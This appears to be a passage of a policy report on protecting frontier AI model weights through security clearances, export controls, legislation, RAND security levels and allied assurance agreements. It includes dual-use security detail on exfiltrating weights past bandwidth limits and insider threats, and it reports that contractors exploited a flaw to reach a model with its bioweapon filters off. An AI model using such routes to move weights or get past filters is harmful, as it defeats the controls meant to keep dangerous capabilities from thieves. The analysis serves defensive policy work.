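Weights also fall outside the weaker protection for controlled unclassified information. The Department of Defense's manual for contractors excludes information that a company keeps on its own systems if it neither came from the government nor was created for the government. The 110 cyber security requirements for defence contractors therefore don't apply to a developer's commercial weights.

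### Could the government get round the limit?

The simplest way for the government to gain the power to classify a model's weights would be to pay for the model. If the Pentagon hired a developer to train one, the weights would be produced for the government, and officials could classify them. A grant could have the same effect if it funded the weights themselves. A contractor or grantee who creates something that seems to need classification must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

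A developer might also take a model it already sells and train it further on SECRET sonar recordings for the US Navy. The new model could reproduce parts of the recordings, so officials would probably treat its weights as classified. The original weights would stay unclassified, even though a thief who took them would have a model that can do almost everything the new one can.

The government could instead leave the weights unclassified and write security requirements into its contracts, as it does for unclassified drawings. A developer that lied about its compliance could face a claim under the False Claims Act. This would work only with developers that want the contract, and the government has less bargaining power with an AI developer than with a maker of submarine valves. Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the US National Security Agency, pointed out that the government depends on AI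 it cannot build itself (Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*).

The government could also obtain a copy of the weights. A 2025 bill would have required developers to hand over weights and code on request for any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Officials would control their copy and could perhaps classify it, but classifying it would make little sense while the company used an identical copy to serve customers.

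Some American laws restrict information that the government neither owns nor paid for. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret. Such an order could cover a new training technique if a developer tried to patent it, but it would not cover weights, because developers have no reason to put them in a patent application.

Export controls cover more, because they apply to private technology whether or not anyone seeks a patent. As Just Security explained, showing controlled technology to a foreign employee inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. In January 2025 the Commerce Department published a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but it abandoned the rule that May. It used other export powers against Anthropic in June 2026. These controls determine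 who may receive a model, but they are poorly suited to making a company protect it from theft, since a developer that exports nothing may comply with them and still have weak security.

### The exception for nuclear weapons

The Atomic Energy Act comes closest to a rule that could cover privately made secrets. It restricts all data on the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, and on making the nuclear material for them, unless the government has released it. Lawyers call such data "born secret" because the restriction applies as soon as the data exists, without an official's decision. If a physicist worked out a warhead design at home, with no government money or documents, the design would still be restricted.

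In 1979 the government used the Atomic Energy Act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer had relied largely on public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar material, so no higher court decided whether such a broad rule is compatible with free speech.

The Act does not cover model weights as a class, because they are not data about nuclear weapons. But if a model could produce a workable warhead design, that design might be restricted data. Officials could then argue that the weights were too, because anyone who had them could obtain the design. No court appears to have ruled on this.

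Congress could write a similar law for weights. The law would have to say which weights it covered, and any fixed definition could soon be out of date as developers found ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. The 2025 bill tried to deal with this by letting the energy secretary propose a new definition, which would take effect only if Congress approved it.

### What developers have agreed to

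Leading developers already do a good deal of government work. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. Company staff who work on those networks normally need clearances.

Suppose a Navy analyst uses one of these models to compare SECRET sonar recordings. The clearance rules protect the recordings, the analyst's questions, the model's answers and the computers running that copy of the model. A spy who could not get into the classified network might still steal the same weights from the developer's commercial network.

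Developers also let the government test their models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, had made agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release. The center had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

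An executive order of 2 June 2026 added a second review. It lets the US National Security Agency decide which models are advanced enough to qualify and sets up a process for developers to submit them voluntarily before release, according to *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026). Semafor reported that officials were asking for the models 30 days before release.

These reviews test what a model can do, so a model can pass every test even if its weights are easy to steal. The reviews may also miss the models most worth stealing. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with President Trump, warned that a developer could keep a powerful model for internal use and never disclose it under the June order. It proposed that developers disclose any system at or above the current state of the art, at any stage of development.

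### Memorandum 11 and the "willing" companies

President Trump signed a memorandum on AI and national security on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, the intelligence agencies and the US National Security Agency to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced American AI. The agencies may:

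- share intelligence about threats
- attack a company's systems in joint exercises to find weaknesses
- help to vet its staff
- carry out security research that companies could not do alone
- improve the physical and cyber security of data centres
- give technical support like that which defence contractors receive

Much of this would help protect commercial weights, and a developer needs no classified contract to receive it. For instance, an agency that knew which hackers were targeting a data centre could warn the company and help it look for them. But the memorandum sets no minimum level of security, gives inspectors no right of entry and does not penalise a developer that declines. It also does not provide for telling allies how well a developer is protected. It directs the State Department to plan how to share findings with allies, but those findings concern threats from foreign AI.

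The memorandum is much stricter about the government's own access to AI. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable or substantially change a system the military relies on without the government's approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they can grant exceptions for up to a year. A supplier therefore risks its contracts if it keeps the ability to switch off a military system, but not if it turns down help with protecting its weights.

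The agencies had 120 days, until 3 October, to develop the partnerships. There appears to be no public list of the companies that joined or of the help they received. More may have happened than is public, because both sides have reasons to keep security work quiet and the memorandum called for a classified annex. The September warning about distillation concerned one of the threats the memorandum names, but the agencies could have issued it without any partnership.

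Some specialists were still asking for much more at the end of November. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argued that Washington must treat developers' security as a national responsibility rather than a private business decision.

### What Congress might require

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones.

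| Proposal | Stage | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | discussion draft in the House | safety frameworks, incident reports and government evaluators inside companies |
| MONITOR Act | Senate bill | government approval before an advanced model's release |
| FRONTIER Act | revised House bill | in its July version, audits, risk assessments and incident reports; no binding federal safety standards |

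These proposals mainly address what models might do, rather than who might steal them. The SAFE AI Act would include civil penalties and an emergency power to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Government evaluators inside a company might notice poor security, but they would be there mainly to examine models.

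The July version of the FRONTIER Act had two provisions that resemble parts of the clearance system. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on LessWrong, developers would have to report unauthorised access to model weights even if it had caused no harm, and disclose their ultimate owners to the Commerce Department. Under a clearance, the government would use such information to decide whether to trust the company with secrets, but the bill would not require that decision.

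Another measure, a provision in the Intelligence Authorization Act for an "AI Security Playbook", drew directly on clearance practice. According to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, the playbook would cover the protection of weights, insider threats, clearance decisions and network access. It could show a developer what good security looks like, but guidance alone does not oblige a company to follow it.

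None of the three main proposals is law, and they may change a great deal or fail. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills passed committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September.

For now, the clearest American duties concerning model weights come from California state law. Since January 2026, it has required the largest frontier developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights. Developers choose the measures themselves but can face penalties for misleading statements about them.

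### Britain and France

British clearance rules have much the same gap. They protect information used in government business, so London-based Google DeepMind has no general duty under them to protect its commercial weights as if they were SECRET.

Under Britain's National Security Act 2023, stealing a trade secret for a foreign power can lead to 14 years in prison. Ministers can also attach security conditions when an investor buys into an AI company, but this power covers only deals since November 2020, so it does not apply to Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind.

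The French penal code protects classified information that concerns national defence, and its wording does not require the state to own that information. France could therefore have a stronger case than the United States for classifying the weights of Mistral, its leading developer. There is no public sign that it has done so, and Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models.

France also has a scheme for private know-how that doesn't qualify as a defence secret. Laboratories and companies can set up restricted zones for sensitive research, and anyone who wants access needs permission after a government check. Private companies generally join by choice, as they do under Memorandum 11, but the French scheme makes it a crime to enter a zone without permission.

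The European Union's AI Act also requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and the equipment it runs on. This requirement applies to American developers as well as Mistral. It comes closer than any clearance rule to a legal duty to guard commercial weights, but the Act doesn't specify what kind of attacker the protection must withstand. The European Commission enforces the requirement and, unlike a national security authority, has no role in vetting a company's engineers.

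### Should protection be compulsory?

The main argument for a legal duty is that a developer would suffer only part of the harm from a theft. If criminals used stolen weights to attack hospitals, the hospitals and their patients would suffer most of the harm. A developer that weighed only its own losses would therefore spend too little on security, and one that spent more than its rivals could fall behind them. A legal duty would require all developers to pay for security.

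Companies also face attackers they cannot match. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2025) compared AI laboratories to private nuclear facilities and argued that disclosure rules were nowhere near enough. *Beyond corporate promises*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that the government has intelligence and long experience in cyber security that could help developers. That is a good reason to offer help, but willing companies can already get it. Compulsory rules matter for unwilling companies, which may be the easiest to steal from. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups argued that voluntary commitments cover only what companies agree to.

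Opponents worry about secrecy. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warned that treating an issue as an existential threat can move decisions into a small circle, with less debate and oversight. The voluntary review of new models is an example. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported that the details stayed private after officials met developers in August 2026. According to the AI Now Institute's *The new secret White House AI rulebook*, only participating companies could see the framework. So outsiders cannot judge whether the tests are any good. If the weights themselves were classified, a researcher who found a dangerous flaw in a model might need official permission to publish the evidence.

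Classification would also exclude many of the people who build the models, because the United States does not give clearances to non-citizens. Just Security cited an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. Some of them are American citizens, so the share without citizenship is lower, but losing even a fifth of its researchers could set a developer back badly.

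Another danger is that developers would come to depend on the government's favour. In February 2026 Anthropic insisted that the Pentagon not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, responded by declaring the company a "supply chain risk", which largely barred it from federal contracts, and the dispute went to court. Anthropic could still sell to other customers, but if it had needed a clearance to train models, revoking it might have closed the company. American courts have been reluctant to review clearance decisions since a Supreme Court ruling in 1988.

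These objections apply more strongly to classifying weights than to requiring companies to protect them. Developers have also tried to influence such requirements. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that a draft law Anthropic had circulated was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

American nuclear power plants already work under a rule like this. Their detailed security plans are unclassified and belong to the companies that run the plants, but the law requires those companies to protect the plans and share them only with people who have passed a background check and need to see them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can inspect the plants and fine the companies. Congress could write a similar rule for model weights without restricting jobs to citizens or making research secret. The regulator could still use its power against developers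 that had annoyed the government, so the law would need to let developers appeal quickly to someone outside the agency.

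## Could a frontier AI developer meet the conditions for a facility clearance?

A leading AI developer would probably fail a facility clearance assessment today, even if the law allowed clearances for model weights. It could solve some of the problems with money and time, but others arise because AI developers hire researchers from all over the world, rent computers from other companies and let the public use their models around the clock.

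If Congress required a SECRET facility clearance for every site that holds the weights of a leading model, officials would assess an American developer's integrity, people, owners and protective measures, as they do for a missile maker. Integrity would probably be the easiest condition to meet. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a claim over pirated books, but large arms companies have settled fraud claims and kept their clearances.

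### Who would need a clearance?

A developer's employees would be harder to clear, because the United States does not give clearances to non-citizens. CSET's *Voices of Innovation* (July 2023) estimates that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the country were born or educated abroad. CSET listed the 100 AI researchers at American institutions with the most papers between 2010 and 2021, the 100 with the most citations, and the 100 with the highest h-index, a score that combines the two. The three overlapping lists contained 217 people, including 50 from China, 14 from India and 10 from the United Kingdom.

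CSET's data on these 217 researchers is weak evidence about the staff of AI developers. About 74% held university posts while publishing, and most were late in their careers or had retired. CSET also did not establish anyone's citizenship. Just Security cited a newer count in which 38% of researchers who published at leading conferences had earned their first degree in China, but that count also includes researchers outside companies. A citizens-only rule would exclude many researchers, but outsiders cannot tell how many because developers do not publish their own figures.

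The number matters less if few people need a clearance. A researcher can test a model without a copy of its weights by sending instructions to software on the secured machines, which runs the test and returns only the result. RAND recommends such restricted interfaces from SL3 upwards. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, told AI Frontiers that most work at AI companies would not require direct access to the full weights.

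Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless the company drastically cut the number of people with access, for example to the low tens. Others thought this unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. The experts may not all have been counting the same people. Engineers who cannot read the weights but can change the software that protects them could give themselves access, and so could administrators who control the accounts. A realistic core group would include these people as well as those who handle weights in their daily work.

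A developer might have to move only a few people off the work if few jobs required a clearance. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer has 1,500 researchers and engineers, 30% of whom are not citizens. If all 1,500 needed a clearance, the company would have to move 450 people. If only 60 needed one, and the same share were not citizens, it would have to move 18. Most companies could find other work for 18 people, but the project would suffer if some of them had built the training system.

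### What would vetting cost?

Insiders are a real risk. *Security* recounts that an engineer took more than 500 documents on chip design from Google, which most people regard as a leader in security.

The government could avoid the citizenship problem by vetting people without clearing them. Mitch and colleagues describe one option in which officials would investigate employees, including foreigners, and share the results with the developer, which would decide who gets access. Officials would need new legal powers to do this. A simpler option is to check names against security databases and tell the company only whether each person passed. American chemical plants once had to screen staff against the terrorist watchlist in this way, and the programme identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism. Such checks would be less useful against a foreign intelligence service, which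 can recruit someone who is on no list.

A full background investigation can take months or years, and Mitch and colleagues noted that DCSA already had a substantial backlog in 2025. Developers often release new models within months of each other, so a new engineer could still be waiting for clearance when the next model comes out. Graded vetting limits this delay to the few people who can move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards.

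Employment law also complicates screening. California bars employers from asking about criminal history on an initial job application. Federal law generally forbids companies from preferring citizens over refugees and many permanent residents, unless a law or government contract requires it. A compulsory clearance would protect a developer from a complaint under this federal law, but the developer might not be protected if it adopted a citizens-only rule voluntarily.

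The biggest drawback of a clearance could be that researchers leave or never come. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) spoke to Chinese engineers and researchers, several of whom described US customs officers confiscating and searching their devices or those of friends and colleagues. These accounts suggest that security measures can deter people, but they don't show how many. But CSET found that 87% of the foreign-born or foreign-educated researchers on its lists still had an American affiliation in September 2022. Established researchers may tolerate a lot before they move, because they have more to give up than a student choosing between Beijing and San Francisco.

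### Foreign investors and cloud companies

Several developers have taken money from foreign government funds. Singapore's GIC and the Qatar Investment Authority invested in Anthropic in 2025, and Abu Dhabi's MGX invested in OpenAI in 2024. OpenAI's largest foreign shareholder is probably the Japanese company SoftBank, which held about 11% at the end of 2025. From SL4 upwards, RAND's lists include vetting investors.

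The developer would have to declare many of these ties. On the American form for reporting foreign interests, a company must state whether any foreigner owns 5% or more of a class of its shares, and whether foreign customers provide 30% or more of its revenue. A company that sells AI worldwide might well answer yes to both. That would not disqualify it, but officials would have to decide what influence the ties gave foreigners over the company.

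The usual FOCI remedies, such as a board resolution or cleared independent directors, would work quite well for a passive investor such as a sovereign fund, which invests for a return and does not need access to the model weights to earn one.

These remedies work less well when a foreign partner also provides the building. In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a large data centre in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 would build and OpenAI and Oracle would operate. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, chairs both G42 and MGX. An independent director's vote against giving MGX any weights would not stop Emirati officials from entering a building in their own country. The developer would have to keep its most sensitive weights out of the building or rely on hardware that protects them even from someone with physical access to the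 machine.

Ownership would be a bigger obstacle for Google DeepMind if Britain were granting the clearance. DeepMind's American parent owns all of it, and the British authorities would regard that parent as foreign. Under the equivalent of an American proxy agreement, cleared British citizens would run DeepMind independently of Google. But DeepMind trains its models on Google's computers and supplies models for Google's products, so separating the two would take away most of what makes DeepMind a frontier developer. Britain would more likely have to accept Google's influence and ask the United States to vouch for the parent.

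Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic and supply its computing power, but both are American, and the FOCI rules cover only foreign interests. The rules therefore do not address domestic rivals such as Google, which sells models that compete with Anthropic's. Each cloud company would need a clearance for its part of the work. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already serve classified customers from isolated systems, but it would be difficult to extend similar protection to the much larger data centres that serve their other customers.

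### How many places hold one model?

A locked room protects documents well because they stay in one place and few people need them at once, but the weights of a popular model are in use all day in many places. A developer could have one model in all five of the settings that RAND considered: training, research, use by its own staff, service to the public and use on a customer's computers.

| Use of the weights | Sites that hold them | Who runs the sites | Could this use work without an internet connection? |
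|---|---|---|---|
| training | one in Texas | cloud company A | yes, but moving data and code in would be slower |
| research and staff use | one in Oregon | cloud company A | partly; staff would lose access from ordinary laptops |
| public service | three in the United States, one in Ireland, one in Japan | cloud companies A and B | no |
| a customer's own computers | one government laboratory | the laboratory | yes, for that customer only |

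The weights are at eight sites. The developer also has offices in San Francisco and London, where staff can send commands to those sites, and it pays a company in the Philippines to rate the model's answers. In total, this involves 11 sites, five organisations and five countries. At least seven groups of people matter: researchers, engineers who train and deploy the model, the developer's security administrators, the cloud companies' administrators, data centre technicians and guards, the laboratory's staff, and the people who rate answers.

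These groups do not all need the same vetting. The raters use the model but should have no way to reach its weights. They still belong in the count, because a flaw can give them more access than anyone intended. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to use models beyond their assigned work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, they could reach Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, for about two weeks. Anthropic fixed the flaw the day it received the tip, and nobody took any weights.

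American officials could assess the six sites in the United States, but they would need the Irish and Japanese authorities to assess the other two. Even an American law would therefore depend on allies' assurances, unless it required the developer to move all its weights to the United States.

There are also many more copies of the model than sites. If each of the five public sites ran 1,000 copies to meet demand, there would be 5,000 in total. Unlike a page of a secret report, each copy contains everything, so a spy would need to steal only one to get the whole model.

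### What could isolation fix?

Air-gapping, or disconnecting a computer from outside networks, would protect weights that only a few people use. In May 2025 an OpenAI representative, accompanied by armed security officers, carried the weights of the company's o3 model into Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases. According to *The classified frontier* (2026), someone had to bring them by hand because the laboratory's Venado supercomputer is on an isolated classified network. But OpenAI was also serving o3 to the public, so the laboratory's precautions protected only its own copy.

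A developer could isolate its training site and its stored copies in much the same way. This would slow work down, because engineers might have to travel to the site to fix a fault and every software update would need checking before installation. RAND's SL5 list allows such delays and puts security ahead of keeping the system available.

A developer cannot completely isolate the copies of a model that serve customers, because they have to receive questions and send replies. RAND's SL5 list makes an exception to complete isolation for this reason. Nevo told AI Frontiers that there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody could extract its weights. Isolation would also prevent distillation, which relies on a model's answers, but it would shut out paying customers.

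Anthropic survived the 18 days in June 2026 when export restrictions led it to suspend two models worldwide. But unless a government bought their current model, few developers could isolate it permanently and still pay for the next one.

Limiting how fast data can leave the machines is a compromise. Suppose the model takes up 2 terabytes, each copy sends out 200 megabytes of answers a day, and the hardware allows no more than that. A thief who took over one copy's entire output would need 10,000 days, or about 27 years, to extract the weights. But a thief who could use a tenth of the output of all 1,000 copies at a site would need only 100 days. The limit therefore works best if someone also looks for small, steady leaks across many machines. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought they would be ineffective and would severely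 harm legitimate use.

Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect data while a computer processes it, had much broader support. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step, although in 2024 it was not ready for large-scale commercial use with AI. It could let a developer run weights in a cloud company's building without trusting every administrator there. It would not help if the developer's own staff approved a malicious program to run inside the protected area.

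### How secure are developers today?

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, according to two people familiar with the matter (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). SL3 is the level that should stop criminal groups and most insiders but not capable state hackers.

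Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a good reason to doubt the exact level, since many of the measures on RAND's lists can't be seen from outside. But Anthropic had conceded the main point in its August risk report, where it placed sophisticated insiders, and states that attack through a series of previously unknown software flaws, outside the scope of its safeguards. It added that no frontier developer met the standard of protecting against them.

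A developer at or just below SL3 would fail the assessment of protective measures. RAND's SL3 list includes the standard that American contractors must meet to handle unclassified drawings, so the developer's security would be roughly what a contractor's ordinary network should have. Officials would not approve such a network for SECRET files, and most of the known thefts from defence contractors were from networks of this kind.

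Other evidence from 2025 and 2026 is less systematic but supports the same conclusion. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) cites an April 2025 report by Gladstone AI, a consultancy, which found that some attacks costing less than $20,000 could paralyse a data centre. That finding concerns sabotage more than theft, but Gladstone AI also warned that Chinese-made parts in data centres could give attackers a way in. In September 2026 CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* described how researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, had broken into OpenAI. Breaking into a company's systems is not the same as reaching its model weights, but a state has far more resources than a small firm.

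Developers are trying to improve their security. OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA to help counter foreign spies (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). When Anthropic delayed its next model to January, Amodei said the company could wait longer if its progress on safety and security was not satisfactory by then (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that governments should require developers to do more.

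### Would it be enough to clear a small core?

Officials could require clearances only for the people and sites that hold the raw weights of the most capable models. Arnold proposed something similar for the whole industry. Low-risk models would stay unregulated, while developers of high-risk ones would need cleared staff and government-audited data centres. IFP, an American think tank, has published a plan for a national effort to reach SL5 that also covers personnel and facilities.

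The San Francisco developer's core could consist of the Texas and Oregon sites, perhaps 60 of its own staff, and the cloud company's employees who look after the machines. American officials could assess all of it without asking another government. Most researchers would keep their jobs and work through the restricted interface. The company could also require two people to approve any movement of weights, as the US National Security Agency did for sensitive data after Snowden's leaks, so that a dishonest employee could not move them alone.

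This arrangement would protect a model well until its release. Then the developer would copy the same weights to five public sites outside the core, and a thief would have little reason to attack the Texas site. Limiting who may use a model does not solve this. Anthropic lets only invited customers use Mythos 5, but the widely available Fable 5 has the same weights with different safeguards, so a thief who copied Fable 5's weights would also have Mythos 5.

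A small core would suit models that a developer keeps for itself. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a stronger model, "Model 2", that it had no current plans to release outside the company, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The weights of such a model could stay in the core for as long as the company used it. The core would protect the techniques behind the model less well, because many researchers outside the core would know them.

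For public models, the developer could use fewer sites and protect each one better. If it served everyone from one site in the United States, officials would have four fewer public sites to assess and no foreign ones. Customers in Japan would wait slightly longer for answers, and a power failure at the site could cut off every customer. RAND also recommended developing sealed devices that let a model answer questions but never release its weights. If such devices worked at scale, officials could focus on checking the devices and the few people who load weights into them.

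Until then, a clearance would be most useful in the months between training and release, when the developer has the largest lead to lose. But the developer earns little from a model before release, so it has a strong incentive to keep that period as short as possible.

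## What would allies have to agree on to vouch for each other's AI developers?

Allies would need a new agreement, or an annex to an existing one, before one government could vouch for its AI developers to another. Britain and the United States have had a general security agreement since 1961, but it covers classified information the governments share. An annex could add model weights, much as Canada and Ukraine included some unclassified information in their treaty.

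The two governments could start from existing defence provisions for most of the annex, but would have to change each of them.

| Decision | Defence provision to copy | What AI would change |
|---|---|---|
| which models and secrets to cover | classification levels and tables of equivalent markings | No official marks a developer's weights, so governments must define covered models and update the definition often. |
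| the minimum standard | NATO's minimum checks before a facility clearance | The checks must cover chips and data centres as well as rooms and documents. |
| who answers for security | the national security authority | The authority needs AI specialists and legal power over private weights. |
| what an assurance states | NATO's facility clearance sheet | The sheet must name the model, count its copies and admit weaknesses. |
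| who may inspect | the host government, with foreign visits by consent | Partners should join some tests, because the methods are new. |
| how fast to report a theft | the duty to report a possible loss immediately | The deadline should be in hours, and the report must explain what the model can do. |
| what follows a withdrawal | notice to partners, an end to the contract and the return of documents | The partner has nothing to take back, so the host must make the developer act. |

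### Which models would the agreement cover?

A definition based on the amount of computing used in training is the easiest to check. An American export rule of January 2025 set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, but any fixed number goes out of date as training methods improve.

Governments could instead define covered models by what they can do, such as finding unknown flaws in widely used software. This definition is closer to what officials fear, but it requires testing each model first. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues lets the developer decide which models are capable enough to need protection. A foreign government could hardly rely on that, because a developer could avoid inspections by leaving its newest model off the list. As a compromise, developers could report every model above a computing threshold, and officials could decide which ones to cover.

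Thiergart and colleagues also want to protect research software, the data that goes into a model and the answers that come out, since a competitor could train its own model on the answers (distillation). A first agreement should probably cover only the weights, the keys that decrypt them and the systems that guard them, because inspectors can count keys and copies of the weights but not the people who remember a training technique.

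### Which security standard could allies use?

Assessors already know how to check the 110 American requirements for unclassified defence drawings, but RAND puts those requirements only at SL3. The rules for Top Secret rooms are much stricter, but officials wrote them mainly for places where people read and discuss documents.

Standards for commercial data centres have gaps too. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that they rarely require enough protection against spies who pick up signals that electronic equipment gives off. It recommended starting from NIST's controls for high-impact systems and adding controls specific to AI.

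The SL5 Standard for AI Security also builds on NIST's work. Its first version, which Thiergart and colleagues updated in June 2026, has 43 controls in 10 families, written as additions to NIST's general catalogue. It covers what a developer must plan years ahead, such as buildings, chips and staff, and leaves many other necessary controls to later versions.

The building rules come from ICD 705, the US intelligence agencies' directive on secure rooms. Every computer with network access to protected information must be in a "red zone", an enclosure with continuous walls, floor and ceiling, and normally no windows. People enter through a chamber with two interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind an employee. Shielding keeps radio signals in, and all equipment must be wired.

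The weights stay in a smaller area within this network, the "weight enclave", where computers run only code that staff have tested and signed. Hardware limits how much data can leave over the network, and larger transfers must use encrypted physical media. The whole network is cut off from outside networks, so the standard suits training and a developer's own research but not a service for the public.

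Thiergart and colleagues adapted the government's rules for a private company. They replace ICD 705's references to classified information with references to covered models and related secrets. Anyone who enters a red zone without an escort must be in the company's highest vetting tier, and two such people must be present at all times. Employees fill in a private version of the US clearance questionnaire, and the company rescreens those in the top tier every 13 months.

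In the updated text, the SL5 Task Force describes a second route, in which the government investigates staff and decides whom to trust. The task force considers this the strongest option but says it may require new legal authority.

Several of the questions that Thiergart and colleagues leave open are ones that allies would have to answer:

- Does approval by a company's own security chief give real assurance, compared with approval by a government?
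- How should a company compare the screening of non-American staff and foreign offices with American screening?
- Can anyone secure a long-distance network link against a hostile state, even with two encryption devices in a row?

An allied agreement would settle the first question, because government officials would approve the site. It could settle the second if each government vetted the people at sites in its own country. The third question is technical and matters if researchers in London want to work on weights stored in Texas.

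The draft is also an American project. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes the SL5 Task Force's mission as giving "U.S. AI Labs" the option of reaching SL5 within three to six months of deciding to, although it lists foreign governments among those that would need to cooperate.

If allies demanded SL5 now, probably no developer would pass, but accepting SL3 would mean vouching for sites that a hostile intelligence agency could probably steal from. Allies would do better to state in each assurance which level a site has reached, as they do in facility clearances, and let the partner decide whether that is enough.

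### Britain vouches for a London site

Suppose a British developer has trained a model that is exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. It has not released the model, and its researchers use it at a single site in London. The US government worries that someone could steal the model and use it to attack American power companies.

Suppose also that Parliament has given British officials the power, which they lack today, to inspect such sites, and that the two governments have signed an annex. Washington asks for an assurance, and the British national security authority sends specialists to the site for six weeks, then replies with this sheet.

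| Field | British reply |
|---|---|
| site | one machine room and one office floor in London; no other premises |
| security officer | name and a telephone number that someone answers day and night |
| model and copies | one unreleased model; 12 running copies and one encrypted backup, all on site |
| level reached | SL4, on the evidence of inspection and testing |
| people | 38 can copy the weights or change the systems that guard them; officials have vetted 35, and the other three work under escort |
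| owners | a fund from a third country holds 9%, with no board seat and no access |
| last break-in test | three weeks in May; testers reached the office network but not the weights |
| known weaknesses | an intruder who controlled a host computer might be able to read data on the chips attached to it |
| expiry | six months after issue, or earlier if a listed event occurs |

The fields for the site, the security officer and the expiry date come from NATO's sheet, which also records what level of secrets a site's computers may process. The fields on owners, tests and weaknesses cover what NATO's sheet leaves out. Officials would have to classify the completed sheet because a thief could use it. They could put the level and the expiry date on an unclassified first page for American companies that work with the developer.

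The assurance would lapse automatically if:

- the developer put a copy of the weights anywhere else, including with a cloud company
- someone connected the protected network to an outside one
- the developer trained a more capable model at the site
- an investor gained a board seat or any access to the weights
- someone without vetting gained unescorted access
- British officials had reason to suspect a theft

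NATO's approach is more lenient, because officials review a change before deciding whether the clearance can stand. That is reasonable for a factory that moves once in ten years, but a 2-terabyte model can be sent over a 10-gigabit connection in less than half an hour, so the weights could be in an uninspected building before an official has read the report.

However, automatic lapse can end an assurance even when nobody has done anything wrong. If the developer released the model in the fourth month and copied it to data centres in Ireland and Japan, the assurance would end that day. The US government would then need assurances from the Irish and Japanese governments too.

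### Inspections, thefts and withdrawals

American specialists would have good reason to attend some of the London tests. Britain has vetted arms companies for decades, but neither country has a record of judging AI sites. The Pentagon's joint cyber assessments offer a model, in which officials from the company's own country take part and American officials decide. In London, American officials would take part and British officials would decide. The developer would probably object that the visitors might learn techniques useful to its American competitors, so the annex should limit them to the security systems and bar them from reading the weights or research code.

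Defence agreements require prompt or immediate reports of a loss, but the annex should set a specific deadline, such as 24 hours from the first reasonable suspicion. Although a report could not recover the weights, it could give others time to prepare. If the flaw-finding model were stolen, American power companies could hurry to repair their software, provided Britain had explained what the model was good at. Britain would also have to correct its report as it learned more, as Mitsubishi Electric did after the 2019 intrusion into its network.

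Withdrawing an assurance is harder to copy. A missile supplier that loses its clearance also loses its contract and its customer's drawings, but the London developer owns its weights and may have no American contract to lose. The annex would therefore have to require each government to have the power to make a developer fix the problem and take its weights offline until it does. Without that power, the only effect of a withdrawal would be that Washington learned the weights were badly protected.

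### Chips, weights and the tiers of 2025

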